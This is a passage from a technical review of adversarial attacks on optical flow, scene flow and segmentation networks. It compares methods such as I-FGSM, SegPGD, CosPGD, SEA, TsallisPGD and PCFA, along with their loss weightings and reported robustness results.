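Schrodi and colleagues attacked PWC-Net, RAFT and Robust FlowNetC, their own version of FlowNetC with a deeper encoder. None of the networks had been fine-tuned on KITTI. They ran the attacks on the KITTI 2015 training scenes, shrunk to 256 by 640 pixels to save computation. They used the ℓ2 loss, a constant step size of α = 0.002, and budgets of 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

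These budgets are small. The largest is about 5 intensity levels of an ordinary 8-bit image, and the smallest is about half a level. With ε = 0.002, the attack's first step uses the whole budget, so that step is identical to FGSM. Later steps can only move a pixel value back to its clean value or to the opposite limit.

The settings also include a momentum of 0.47. Plain I-FGSM has no momentum, so this value is presumably the decay factor for MI-FGSM, which Schrodi and colleagues used as an additional test after adversarial training. At this value, a gradient from three steps earlier keeps about a tenth of its weight.

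I-FGSM severely damaged the flow of all three networks, and in the published examples the attacked flow looked nothing like the original. Schrodi and colleagues had designed one of the three, Robust FlowNetC, to withstand patches, so resistance to a patch gives little assurance against a perturbation of the whole frame. The results by network appear only in a plot whose axis runs to ε = 0.5 although its caption lists budgets up to 0.02, so the plot is not a sound basis for ranking the networks.

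Oskouie, Moin and Kasaei (2024), in *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds*, give exact figures for a similar attack on two flow networks. They perturbed only the first frame of each KITTI pair, with ε = 10/256, about twice the largest budget above. The loss was the end-point error against the true flow. The average errors in pixels were:

| Network | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
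| RAFT | 5.03 | 5.31 | 8.83 | 37.10 |
| FlowNet | 7.79 | 11.33 | 70.19 | 334.93 |

As with classifiers, random noise of the same size did much less harm than the attack. PGD, which takes several steps, added 32.1 pixels to RAFT's error, about eight times the 3.8 pixels added by single-step FGSM. When PGD changed only one colour channel, it still raised RAFT's error to between 10.5 and 22.2 pixels, depending on the channel.

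FlowNet's error of 335 pixels may come from a few very large errors, since the end-point error has no upper limit and a network can output motions far longer than any in the scene.

Oskouie and colleagues compared these networks with versions that use depth. RAFT-3D, which receives each pixel's depth as well as its colour, was barely affected. Its error went from 11.16 to 10.63 under FGSM and to 11.99 under PGD. Only the relative changes in error can be compared directly between the two RAFT networks. They credit the depth information for this stability. But FGSM lowered the error instead of raising it, which suggests that the gradient may have pointed the attack in the wrong direction. Without a stronger or gradient-free attack, gradient masking cannot be ruled out as an explanation.

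### Steering the whole field

An attacker targeting a classifier chooses one label, but an attacker targeting a flow network can choose a separate vector for every pixel. For frames of 256 by 640 pixels, the target contains 327,680 numbers, two for each pixel. The attacker can adjust the 983,040 colour values in the two frames, three for every number in the target. The attacker may still be unable to reach a given target, because each colour value can change by at most ε and affects many outputs at once.

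Schrodi and colleagues used two kinds of target to test how much control an attacker has over the predicted flow. In one experiment, they paired KITTI scenes and used the true flow of each as the target for the other. The attack therefore had to make the network predict, for example, the motion of cars that were not in the picture. At ε = 0.02, the predicted flow in the examples was closer to the other scene's flow than to the scene's own true flow.

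They repeated this on ten randomly chosen image pairs with all four budgets. On all three networks, the attack brought the flow closer to its target at every budget, and larger budgets brought it closer. The sample is small because the attack required a lot of computation.

The other target was a flow field in the shape of the number 42, which no natural scene would produce. It required more steps (100). At α = 0.002, 100 steps could move each colour value by a total of 0.2, ten times the largest budget. Most of the steps must therefore have gone into correcting which values should rise and which should fall, not into reaching the limit. The published images show the digits becoming clearer as the number of steps grows.

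Schrodi and colleagues conclude from these results that an attacker can produce virtually any flow. Ten scene pairs and one artificial shape show that very different targets are possible, but not how accurately a network can reproduce a target chosen in advance. Schmalfuss and colleagues later replaced the sign steps with a constrained optimisation, which came closer to its targets.

Such control requires the network's weights and the exact frames. When Schrodi and colleagues computed one perturbation for many frames, it lost most of its effect when limited to a small size. The stereo perturbations had similarly weakened when applied to images from the next moment.

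### Altering one object and preserving the rest

An attack on the whole flow field is obvious in the output. A driving system that checks for smooth motion across the road could reject a flow field full of sudden changes. In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022), Koren, Talker and colleagues therefore tried to alter the flow of vehicles while leaving the background flow unchanged.

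Their attack uses two masks. The target mask marks the N pixels whose flow should change, and the perturbation mask marks the pixels that the attacker may alter. If V is the original flow and V′ the attacked flow, the attack raises

L = (mean of |V′ − V| over the target) − λ · (mean of |V′ − V| over all other pixels)

where |V′ − V| is the sum of the absolute changes in the two flow components. The second part is the consistency term. Suppose one perturbation changes a car's flow by 20 pixels and the background's by 6, while another changes them by 16 and 0.5. With λ = 0 the first scores higher, 20 to 16. With λ = 1 the second does, 15.5 to 14.

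The update is I-FGSM multiplied by the perturbation mask. It changes only the first frame because KITTI provides object labels only for that frame. Koren and colleagues added a little white noise to the original flow before the first step because the loss has no usable gradient at the clean frames, where V′ equals V.

They tested five networks fine-tuned on KITTI: RAFT, LiteFlowNet, VCN, HD3 and PPAC. Most experiments used only two attack steps. They limited the average absolute change over the whole image to 0.004, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image. A local attack, which alters only the vehicles, can concentrate the same total change in fewer pixels. If vehicles cover a tenth of the image, each of their colour values can change by 0.04, which makes the perturbation easier to see.

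With local attacks, the consistency term cut the unwanted change in the rest of the scene by 35% on average, with little effect on the vehicles' flow. With global attacks, which may alter every pixel, it cut the unwanted change by 60% and strengthened the effect on the vehicles by 60%.

The stronger effect is surprising, because an extra condition cannot raise the maximum change in the vehicles' flow that a perturbation within the budget can cause. The attack without the consistency term therefore cannot have been near its maximum after two steps. With 20 or 100 steps, the term might produce a smaller gain, or a loss.

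The consistency term also helped global attacks transfer to other networks. For RAFT, it increased the strength of black-box attacks by an average of 44% across the attacked networks.

To measure the attacks' practical effects, Koren and colleagues passed the attacked flow to a program that estimates the time until a collision. They compared the error in this estimate with the scores of three detection methods. One method uses the flow to warp the second frame back onto the first and measures how well they agree. The other two smooth the first frame slightly and measure how much the flow changes. At an equal detection score, attacks with the consistency term caused up to three times as much error in the collision time as attacks without it. The difference was large for global attacks and much smaller for local ones.

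### Scene flow from LiDAR

LiDAR sensors measure distances with a laser and return a cloud of points. Scene flow is the motion of each point in three dimensions. An attacker can alter a point cloud by moving its points, but this also changes the scene flow that the network has to estimate.

In *FlowCraft*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2025) object to the point-cloud experiments of Oskouie and colleagues, who moved the points of the first cloud but kept the original flow as the reference. This can count a correct match as an error. Suppose a point lies at 10 metres in the first cloud and at 12 metres in the second, so its flow is 2 metres. If the attacker moves it to 10.5 metres in the first cloud, its flow becomes 1.5 metres. A network that outputs 1.5 metres has matched the point correctly, but comparing its output with the original flow gives an error of 0.5 metres.

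The published numbers support the objection. Oskouie and colleagues used a budget of ε = 2. If this means a shift of 2 units along each attacked axis, a network that matched every shifted point perfectly would show an error of 2 when the attack uses one axis and 2√3 (about 3.46) when it uses all three. On KITTI, PGD raised FLOT's error from 0.11 to between 1.69 and 1.87 with one axis and to 3.82 with three. It raised FlowNet3D's error to between 1.69 and 2.02 with one axis and to 3.14 with three. Random shifts raised both networks' errors to about 2.38. Much of the apparent damage may therefore come from the reference.

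A third network, HPLFlowNet, reached only 0.20 and so appeared robust. Its output stayed close to the original flow, which would be wrong if the points had really moved that far.

Mahima and colleagues avoid the problem by moving points in the second cloud. The reference flow belongs to the points of the first cloud, which stay in place. They move only points on vehicles and people, and combine two losses:

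minimise λ₁ · (−average end-point error) + λ₂ · (Chamfer distance), with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5

The Chamfer distance measures how much the shape of the cloud has changed. It adds up the squared distances from every point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. For example, if a cloud has points at 0 and 1 metre and the first point moves by 0.1 metres, the distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. FlowCraft follows the gradient for 100 iterations with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. It takes no sign steps and has no fixed budget.

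FlowCraft was compared with PGD and CosPGD, a variant of PGD that gives pixels, or here points, unequal weights. Both used 100 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.5. The table gives the relative increase in error on DeFlow, a scene flow network trained on the driving dataset Argoverse 2, so a value of 2 means that the error tripled. FlowCraft's global version maximises the error over all points, and its local version only over vehicles and people. The PGD and CosPGD results in the table use the local loss, but the global loss gave nearly the same results.

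| Attack | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Error added per unit of Chamfer distance, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.16 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| CosPGD | 2.15 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| FlowCraft, global | 2.46 | 1.43 | 15.6 |
| FlowCraft, local | 2.91 | 1.79 | 10.8 |

FlowCraft did more damage than PGD and distorted the objects less relative to that damage. This is probably because a sign step moves every targeted point by the full step along every axis, even where the gradient is tiny. An L∞ budget does not penalise this on an image, but on a point cloud it roughens every surface. The experiment does not isolate the benefit of the new loss, because FlowCraft also uses a different optimiser from PGD and does not limit how far a point can move.

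The ranking of the attacks changed when Mahima and colleagues took perturbations made on DeFlow and tested them on other methods. FlowCraft transferred better than PGD to three trained networks on Argoverse 2, but slightly worse to two of them on Waymo. Against NSFP, which fits a new small network to each pair of clouds instead of learning from a dataset, the relative increase in error was 2.58 for PGD, 2.61 for CosPGD and 0.72 for FlowCraft. Against FastNSF, a faster successor to NSFP, the increases were 1.61 for PGD, 1.62 for CosPGD and 0.35 for FlowCraft.

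NSFP finds the flow by reducing a Chamfer distance between the point clouds. FlowCraft keeps the Chamfer distance of its perturbation small, so it preserves much of the geometry NSFP relies on. PGD doesn't limit this distance and distorts the objects more. Mahima and colleagues conclude that an attacker must accept a more visible perturbation to do more damage to methods like NSFP.

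## Weighting the pixels unequally within the attack

When PGD attacks a segmentation network with cross-entropy, most of the gradient can come from pixels whose labels are already wrong. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several attacks that weight the pixels unequally to avoid this. Most rely on class probabilities, which a flow network does not normally produce. The exception is CosPGD, which Agnihotri and colleagues designed for any task with an output at every pixel, including optical flow.

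### Pixels that are already wrong

Suppose a segmentation network has two labels, and an attack has flipped 90 of 100 pixels to the wrong one. The flipped pixels each give the correct label a probability p of 0.01, while the other ten still give it 0.9. With cross-entropy, the gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to the correct label's logit has magnitude 1 − p. The flipped pixels therefore contribute 90 × 0.99 = 89.1 to the summed magnitude, and the other ten contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1. Almost 99% of the total comes from pixels that are already mislabeled, where raising the loss further doesn't help the attack.

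In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) split the loss into one part for correctly classified pixels and one for misclassified pixels. The misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss during their attacks, so they measured an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of by the loss.

They argue that this is why attacks on segmentation need so many steps. One of their examples is a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD images of Cityscapes and attacked at ε = 8/255, which looks moderately robust in a ten-step test but is nearly defenceless against longer attacks. Its mIoU was 28.79% under ten steps of PGD, 17.3% under 20, 9.29% under 40 and 3.95% under 100.

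### SegPGD

SegPGD gives the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = (1 − λ) · Σ (loss at correctly labelled pixels) + λ · Σ (loss at wrongly labelled pixels)

At every step, the attack sorts the pixels again according to the network's current output. The weight λ grows with the step number t, out of T steps in total:

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

In a 100-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. The attack therefore starts by ignoring the misclassified pixels and ends almost as plain PGD, since a λ of 0.5 would weight all pixels equally.

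Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at 0 throughout worked poorly. Once the attack ignores a flipped pixel, later steps can undo the flip by accident. Dense Adversary Generation, the early attack that drops flipped pixels from its sum, is roughly this case, and SegPGD outperformed it. Constant values of λ such as 0.1 or 0.3 have a milder form of the same problem. Two other rising schedules, one logarithmic and one exponential, worked about as well as the linear one.

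The paper's theoretical argument for SegPGD is informal and mainly concerns the first step. Pixels that the network gets wrong on the clean image usually stay wrong after a small change, so the first step can ignore them with little loss and be based on the rest. The same reasoning gives a single-step version, SegFGSM, which uses only the pixels the network classifies correctly and was a stronger attack than FGSM.

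In later steps, the two weights correct the imbalance only slightly. In the example with 90 flipped pixels, λ = 0.25 reduces their contribution to 22.3 and that of the other ten to 0.75, so the flipped pixels still supply 97% of the total. Gu and colleagues likewise found that the wrong pixels' share of the loss was smaller than under PGD but still dominant.

Training on SegPGD images also made the network somewhat more robust than training on PGD images. When Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC with seven attack steps, its mIoU under 100-step PGD was 16.97% after PGD training and 19.23% after SegPGD training. On Cityscapes the difference was smaller, 22.80% against 23.13%.

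### CosPGD

CosPGD replaces the two groups with a weight that varies continuously. It takes the network's probabilities at a pixel as a vector p and compares them with a vector that has a 1 for the correct label and 0 everywhere else. The weight is the cosine of the angle between the two:

w = p_y / ‖p‖₂

where p_y is the probability on the correct label. The attack multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy by w before adding up the pixels. With three labels, the first of them correct, probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) give a weight of 0.88. Probabilities of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) give 0.06, so a confidently wrong pixel almost drops out.

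With two labels, CosPGD's weight cancels the extra pull that cross-entropy gives to confidently wrong pixels, so pixels with p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 both have a pull of about 0.01. A pixel with p = 0.5 has a pull of 0.35, so the attack concentrates on pixels whose label is close to changing.

In a targeted attack, the comparison vector represents the chosen wrong label, and the weight becomes 1 − w. The attack lowers the loss with respect to that label, and pixels whose predictions are already close to it have little influence.

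Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an undefended segmentation network, DeepLabV3, on Pascal VOC. After 100 steps, all three attacks had destroyed most of the segmentation, with an mIoU of 7.01% under PGD, 2.15% under SegPGD and 0.005% under CosPGD.

### SEA

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) combines three attacks, each with a different loss, into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), a counterpart of AutoAttack for segmentation.

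The first loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities differ from the correct label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and its gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct label does, so confidently wrong pixels lose their influence without an explicit weight. For a classifier this would be a serious flaw, because an attack could not change a very confident wrong prediction.

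The second is masked cross-entropy, which leaves pixels that the model misclassifies out of the sum. It resembles SegPGD with λ fixed at 0, a setting that Gu and colleagues rejected.

The third aims at mIoU instead of pixel accuracy. Because mIoU depends on the counts for the whole test set, an attack on one image cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues use an upper bound instead. For each class, the intersection over union is

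correct pixels / (correct pixels + missed pixels + false detections)

Dropping the false detections from the denominator of a class's IoU gives the accuracy on that class, which is at least as high as the IoU. The average accuracy over classes is therefore an upper bound on the mIoU. To lower this bound, the attack divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels of its class in the training set. If bicycles cover 1,000 pixels and roads 100,000, a bicycle pixel counts 100 times as much as a road pixel.

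All three attacks use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, but they also shrink the budget as they run. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, ε, although a larger budget brought accuracy to zero. They therefore run 90 steps with a budget of 2ε, 90 with 1.5ε and 120 with ε, projecting the image into the smaller box each time the budget shrinks. In tests with ε at 8/255 and 12/255, this schedule almost always did better than 300 steps at a constant budget or three random starts of 100 steps each.

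For pixel accuracy, SEA then keeps whichever of the three perturbations gives the lowest accuracy on each image. For mIoU, the effect of changing one image depends on the others, so SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU and switches individual images to another attack whenever this lowers the overall score.

DDC-AT, a PSPNet trained on adversarial images with extra network branches, shows how much a claim of robustness depends on the attack used to test it. On Pascal VOC at ε = 8/255, Gu and colleagues measured an mIoU of 28.46% under ten steps of PGD and 10.51% under 100. Croce and colleagues reduced it to 0.0%. Even at 2/255, SEA left only 0.2% of pixels correct, compared with 3.9% for SegPGD and 7.1% for CosPGD.

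They also trained networks that withstood SEA much better. The improvement came from starting with an ImageNet classifier that was already robust. After 50 epochs of training with two attack steps on Pascal VOC, a network had a pixel accuracy of 2.6% at ε = 4/255 if it started from a normally trained classifier, and 86.7% if it started from a robust one. Using the new losses in adversarial training gave no improvement over cross-entropy.

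SEA has no black-box component like AutoAttack's Square Attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. Croce and colleagues consider this unlikely for networks with ordinary adversarial training.

### EroSeg and TsallisPGD

Two attacks from 2026 change their focus as they proceed, but in opposite directions.

EroSeg, which Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, starts with correctly labelled pixels about which the network is unsure. These often lie near object boundaries or in complex textures. The idea is that errors there spread to more stable neighbours, because a segmentation network uses the surroundings of a pixel to label it. At step t, the attack includes a correctly labelled pixel only if its confidence is below

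τ(t) = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

Foreground pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

The threshold rises fast, from 0.8 at the start to 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five. From then on, EroSeg is nearly the same as masked cross-entropy with extra weight on the foreground. To support the focus on uncertain pixels, Song and colleagues report that attacking only pixels of confidence 1 had very little effect. But cross-entropy has no gradient at a probability of exactly 1, so this would happen even if those pixels were easy to flip.

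On Pascal VOC with a budget of 8/255, EroSeg reduced the mIoU to below 5% after seven steps and below 3% after ten. It lowered the mIoU more than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD did at every number of steps tested. However, Agnihotri and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 0.69% for CosPGD after ten steps in their set-up, so differences between implementations may be as large as differences between the attacks.

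Training on EroSeg images worked slightly better than training on PGD images. DeepLabV3 trained on three-step EroSeg images had an mIoU of 21.62% under 20-step PGD, compared with 21.05% after PGD training. Its mIoU on clean images was also higher, at 73.53% compared with 71.81%. Twenty-step PGD is a weak test for segmentation, so the scores under attack probably overstate the robustness of both networks.

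Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a loss with an adjustable parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

where p is again the probability on the correct label. As q approaches 1, this becomes cross-entropy. For other values, its gradient is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q). With q = −2, the multiplier is p³, which is 0.73 for a pixel with p = 0.9 and one millionth for a pixel with p = 0.01.

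With two labels, the pull is p^(1−q) · (1 − p), and it peaks at

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2 and at 0.5 for q = 0, and moves to 0 as q approaches 1. TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. It therefore gives the most weight first to pixels the network still classifies correctly with fair confidence, then to uncertain ones, and ends by using plain cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates on separate validation images and used it unchanged for every network.

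The example of 90 flipped pixels with p = 0.01 and ten correct ones with p = 0.9 shows how differently these rules divide the pull:

| Rule | Share of the pull from flipped pixels |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 98.9% |
| SegPGD, first step | 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 96.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 85.9% |
| CosPGD | 47.5% |
| Masked cross-entropy, and EroSeg after one step | 0% |
| TsallisPGD, q = −2 | 0.01% |
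| TsallisPGD, q = 0 | 49.7% |

### Comparing the attacks under equal conditions

Croce and colleagues found SegPGD stronger than CosPGD in all 18 of their comparisons by pixel accuracy, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues had reported the opposite. Croce and colleagues' setup may have contributed to this result. They ran both attacks with a fixed step size and a constant budget, but ran their own losses with Auto-PGD and the shrinking budget. Their version of CosPGD also used a sigmoid in place of the softmax.

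A sigmoid converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. When all the scores are high, a CosPGD weight computed with sigmoids barely distinguishes correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. Suppose the three scores at a pixel are 6, 12 and 10, and the first label is correct. The softmax gives that label a probability of 0.002, and the CosPGD weight is also about 0.002. The sigmoids of all three scores are close to 1, so the sigmoid version gives a weight of 0.58. If the second label were correct, the softmax version would give a weight of 0.99, while the sigmoid version would still give 0.58.

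Matyasko and colleagues gave every attack the same optimiser, with Auto-PGD, the shrinking budget and 300 steps. Both groups tested a robust UPerNet, a segmentation network, on Pascal VOC. At ε = 12/255, the remaining pixel accuracy and mIoU were:

| Attack | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | – | 53.1% / 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% / 15.8% | 35.9% / 11.6% |
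| CosPGD | 56.6% / 26.4% | 34.6% / 12.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 38.6% / 15.1% | 38.4% / 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% / 10.3% | 31.5% / 10.1% |
| Masked, balanced by class | 36.9% / 6.7% | – |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7% / 9.7% |
| SEA (three attacks of 300 steps) | 28.1% / 5.5% | – |

The two groups' results for the Jensen–Shannon and masked losses agree closely, so comparing the columns is reasonable. With the better optimiser, SegPGD lowered accuracy by a further 9 points and CosPGD by a further 22, though some of the change for CosPGD may come from the sigmoid. The remaining difference between the two attacks is small. SegPGD left mIoU one point lower than CosPGD did at both 8/255 (39.1% against 40.1%) and 12/255. By pixel accuracy, the two were almost tied at 8/255, and CosPGD was slightly stronger at 12/255.

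CosPGD's large lead on the undefended DeepLabV3 does not carry over to this robust network. But over all 21 combinations of network and budget, CosPGD had a better average rank (1 is the strongest) than SegPGD, with 2.81 against 4.05 by accuracy and 2.57 against 3.52 by mIoU. Plain PGD ranked last on both measures.

TsallisPGD had the best average ranks, 1.38 and 1.57. Its lead in mIoU would probably shrink if the comparison included the class-balanced loss from SEA. The two papers share nine combinations of network and budget, and the balanced loss left a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of them. There is no such comparison between TsallisPGD and EroSeg, so it is unclear whether an attack should begin with confident or uncertain pixels.

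The best weighting also depends on the budget. Croce and colleagues conjecture that with a large budget, flipped pixels are so far from the boundary between labels that they rarely flip back, and a mask can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary, so the attack has to keep them in the loss. On the UPerNet above, the Jensen–Shannon loss did slightly better than the mask at 4/255, reducing accuracy to 88.7% compared with 89.2% for the mask, but it did clearly worse at 12/255.

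The experiments with constant q fit this explanation. On the same network, accuracy was lowest with q = 0.5 at 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255, so ignoring flipped pixels more strictly worked better at larger budgets. At 12/255, accuracy was 52.4% with cross-entropy and 31.5% with q = −1. Gu and colleagues' warning against λ = 0 therefore seems to apply mainly when the budget is small for the network under attack.

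### CosPGD on optical flow

On a flow network, CosPGD applies the softmax to the predicted and target flow vectors at each pixel, turning each into something like probabilities. According to the software's description on PyPI, the Python package index, comparing these distributions is how the attack extends directly to regression, the prediction of real numbers.

Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT on KITTI with zero flow as the target. After three steps, the distance to the target was about 20.6 pixels for both PGD and CosPGD. After 40 steps, it was 7.3 pixels for PGD and 4.8 for CosPGD.

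Weighting the pixels may help because the gradient of the end-point error with respect to a pixel's predicted flow has the same magnitude however far that flow is from its target. If a pixel's weight falls as its flow approaches the target, pixels that are still far from their targets contribute a larger share of the gradient.

The softmax, however, is a poor measure of that distance. For a flow vector (u, v) it gives

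softmax(u, v) = (1 / (1 + e^(v−u)), 1 / (1 + e^(u−v)))

Both entries depend only on the difference u − v. Adding the same number to both components changes the motion but not the weight. For a target of zero flow, the softmax of the target is (0.5, 0.5), and the formula for the targeted weight gives:

| Predicted flow | u − v | Distance to target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0.29 |
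| (10, 10) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| (100, 99) | 1 | 140.7 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The vector (10, 10) gets no weight, even though it is farther from the target than (10, 0). A pixel that moves 141 pixels gets no more weight than one that moves a single pixel.

The weights also depend on the orientation of the image axes. Rotating the vector (10, 10) by 45 degrees gives (14.1, 0), which has the same length, but the weight rises from 0 to 0.29. In a driving scene, static points appear to move away from the point the car is heading towards. On the diagonal that runs through this point from upper left to lower right, u equals v, so those pixels get zero weight however fast they move.

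Despite this, the formula is compatible with the results on RAFT. Against a zero target, the weight cannot exceed 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, and it already reaches 0.288 when the components differ by 5 pixels. Early in the attack, most pixels with large horizontal motion therefore have almost equal weights, and CosPGD behaves much like PGD. Later, pixels whose flow has come close to zero get almost no weight. u and v are rarely exactly equal, and a pixel that starts with no weight can gain some when changes meant for other pixels alter its flow. A weight based directly on the end-point error would keep the useful part of this behaviour without favouring particular directions, and the squared error already does something similar.

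Unequal weighting seems less likely to help untargeted attacks on flow. Every increase in a pixel's error raises the AEE, so reducing the weight of pixels with large errors may lower the score that the attacker wants to raise. Agnihotri and colleagues found that PGD and CosPGD caused similar average errors in this setting, and that F1-all was lower under CosPGD.

KITTI defines F1-all as the percentage of outliers, so a lower value under attack means that fewer pixels went wrong. It is easily confused with the F1 score for classifiers, where lower values are worse. By F1-all, CosPGD was the weaker attack. If two attacks have the same average error, the one that produces fewer outliers concentrates its damage on fewer pixels, but the weighting is meant to spread the damage.

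The softmax may be part of the reason. In the untargeted form, the weight is the cosine between the prediction and the true flow after the softmax, which depends only on the difference u − v. If the true flow is (10, 0), a prediction of (30, 20) has an error of 28 pixels but keeps a weight of 1, because u − v is still 10. A prediction of (0, 10) has an error of only 14 pixels and a weight close to 0. The attack therefore keeps pushing the pixel with the larger error and gives little weight to the other, although both are badly wrong.

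Mahima and colleagues found almost no difference between the two attacks in scene flow, where each point has three motion components. If their attack followed the same formula, this is unsurprising, because motions of a metre or less between two scans change the softmax only moderately. For a true flow of (1, 0, 0) metres and a prediction of zero, the weight is still 0.89.

The formula fails when a network outputs only one number per pixel, such as disparity in stereo matching. The softmax of one number is always 1, so the cosine is 1 at every pixel. An untargeted CosPGD attack is then identical to PGD, and a targeted one gives every pixel a weight of 0, which leaves it no gradient. To use CosPGD here, an attacker would first have to represent the output differently, for instance as probabilities over a range of disparities.

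### Adapting the other attacks to regression

None of the other weighting rules has a version for regression. SegPGD and the masked losses depend on whether a pixel is classified correctly, while the Jensen–Shannon loss, TsallisPGD and EroSeg require a probability for the correct label. Matyasko and colleagues tested only segmentation, and Song and colleagues name object detection as the next task for EroSeg.

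In optical flow, a threshold could replace the class label. An attacker who wants to raise F1-all could drop from the loss every pixel that already counts as an outlier under KITTI's rule, and a targeted attack could drop pixels within, say, half a pixel of the target. Dropped pixels might then cross back over the threshold, as they do in segmentation, and the best threshold would probably depend on the budget.

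The shrinking budget in SEA needs no such adaptation. Like Auto-PGD, it requires only a loss and its gradient, so an attacker could use both on a flow network with the end-point error as the loss. On the robust UPerNet, changing SegPGD's optimiser made more difference than replacing SegPGD with CosPGD. A comparison of weightings on optical flow would therefore need to use the same optimiser for every attack, as Matyasko and colleagues did for segmentation.

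## Sign steps compared with constrained optimisation on optical flow

The strength of an attack depends on its loss and its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into pixel changes. Schmalfuss and colleagues replaced the sign step with constrained optimisation in their Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA), presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022. They argue that FGSM and I-FGSM are poorly suited to measuring robustness because they were designed for speed. An attack gives only a lower bound on how much a network's output can change, so a weak attack makes the network look more stable than it is.

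### How PCFA works

PCFA computes one perturbation for each frame, δ₁ and δ₂, and tries to bring the predicted flow as close as possible to a target:

minimise L(attacked flow, target flow) subject to ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖₂ ≤ ε₂√(2IC)

Here I is the number of pixels in a frame and C is the number of colour channels. A KITTI frame of 1242 by 375 pixels has 465,750 pixels, so the two frames together have about 2.8 million colour values. With ε₂ = 0.005, the L2 norm of the whole perturbation can be at most 8.36. This bound is ε₂ times the square root of the number of values, so ε₂ limits the root-mean-square change per value. If the attack spreads the change evenly, each value moves by about 1.3 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack can also change only 1% of the values, by about 13 levels each.

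I-FGSM enforces its limit by projection, but PCFA adds a penalty to the loss:

φ = L(attacked flow, target flow) + μ · max(0, ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖₂² − ε̂²)

where ε̂ is the full bound, ε₂√(2IC). The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows as soon as the perturbation exceeds it. Schmalfuss and colleagues first derive it with the plain norm, but their code uses squares because the derivative of the plain norm is undefined at δ = 0.

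The weight μ has to be large enough to keep the solution within the bound. Suppose the distance to the target is 10 − 100δ for a single colour value, and the bound is 0.05. With μ = 500, φ is lowest at δ = 0.1, twice the permitted change. With any μ above 1,000, exceeding the bound increases the penalty more than it reduces the distance, so φ is lowest at exactly δ = 0.05. Such a penalty is called exact because a finite weight is enough to solve the constrained problem. A smoother penalty, such as the square of the excess, would always leave the solution slightly outside the bound, and the attacker would have to solve a series of problems with growing weights.

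Halving the bound in this example doubles the μ required. The settings in the supplement by Schmalfuss and colleagues follow the same pattern. For zero flow with the AEE as the loss, μ rises from 50,000 at ε₂ = 0.05 to 5 million at ε₂ = 0.0005, and the product of μ and ε₂ is always 1,000 or 2,500.

PCFA minimises φ with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from how its gradient changed over recent steps. Suppose the function is a² + 100b² and the attack is at (a, b) = (1, 0.1). The gradient is (2, 20) and the second derivatives are 2 and 200. Dividing each gradient entry by its second derivative gives (1, 0.1), and subtracting this from the current point gives the minimum, (0, 0). A sign step changes both values by the same amount, so with α = 0.3, b alternates between 0.1 and −0.2. L-BFGS needs several steps because it has to estimate the second derivatives,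 but it can move each value by a different amount. The penalty has a kink at the bound, which can cause problems for optimisers like L-BFGS, though Schmalfuss and colleagues report that L-BFGS worked well in practice.

The colours must also stay between 0 and 1. Earlier flow attacks clipped them, whereas PCFA can use a change of variables from an attack on classifiers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It optimises a variable w for each colour value and computes the attacked value as

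x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

A w of 0 gives a colour value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. No finite w can leave the valid range, so the attack needs no clipping. But colours near the limits respond weakly to changes in w. A small change moves a value of 0.98 about one-thirteenth as far as a value of 0.5.

### The choice of loss

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested three losses on RAFT, using the KITTI test frames, ε₂ = 0.005 and 20 L-BFGS steps. Combining the results from the paper and its supplement gives both distances for the zero-flow target, in pixels:

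| Loss | Distance to target, clipping | Distance to target, change of variables | Distance from initial flow, change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEE | 3.76 | 3.54 | 29.31 |
| Squared error | 10.51 | 7.46 | 25.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 32.37 | 0.00 |

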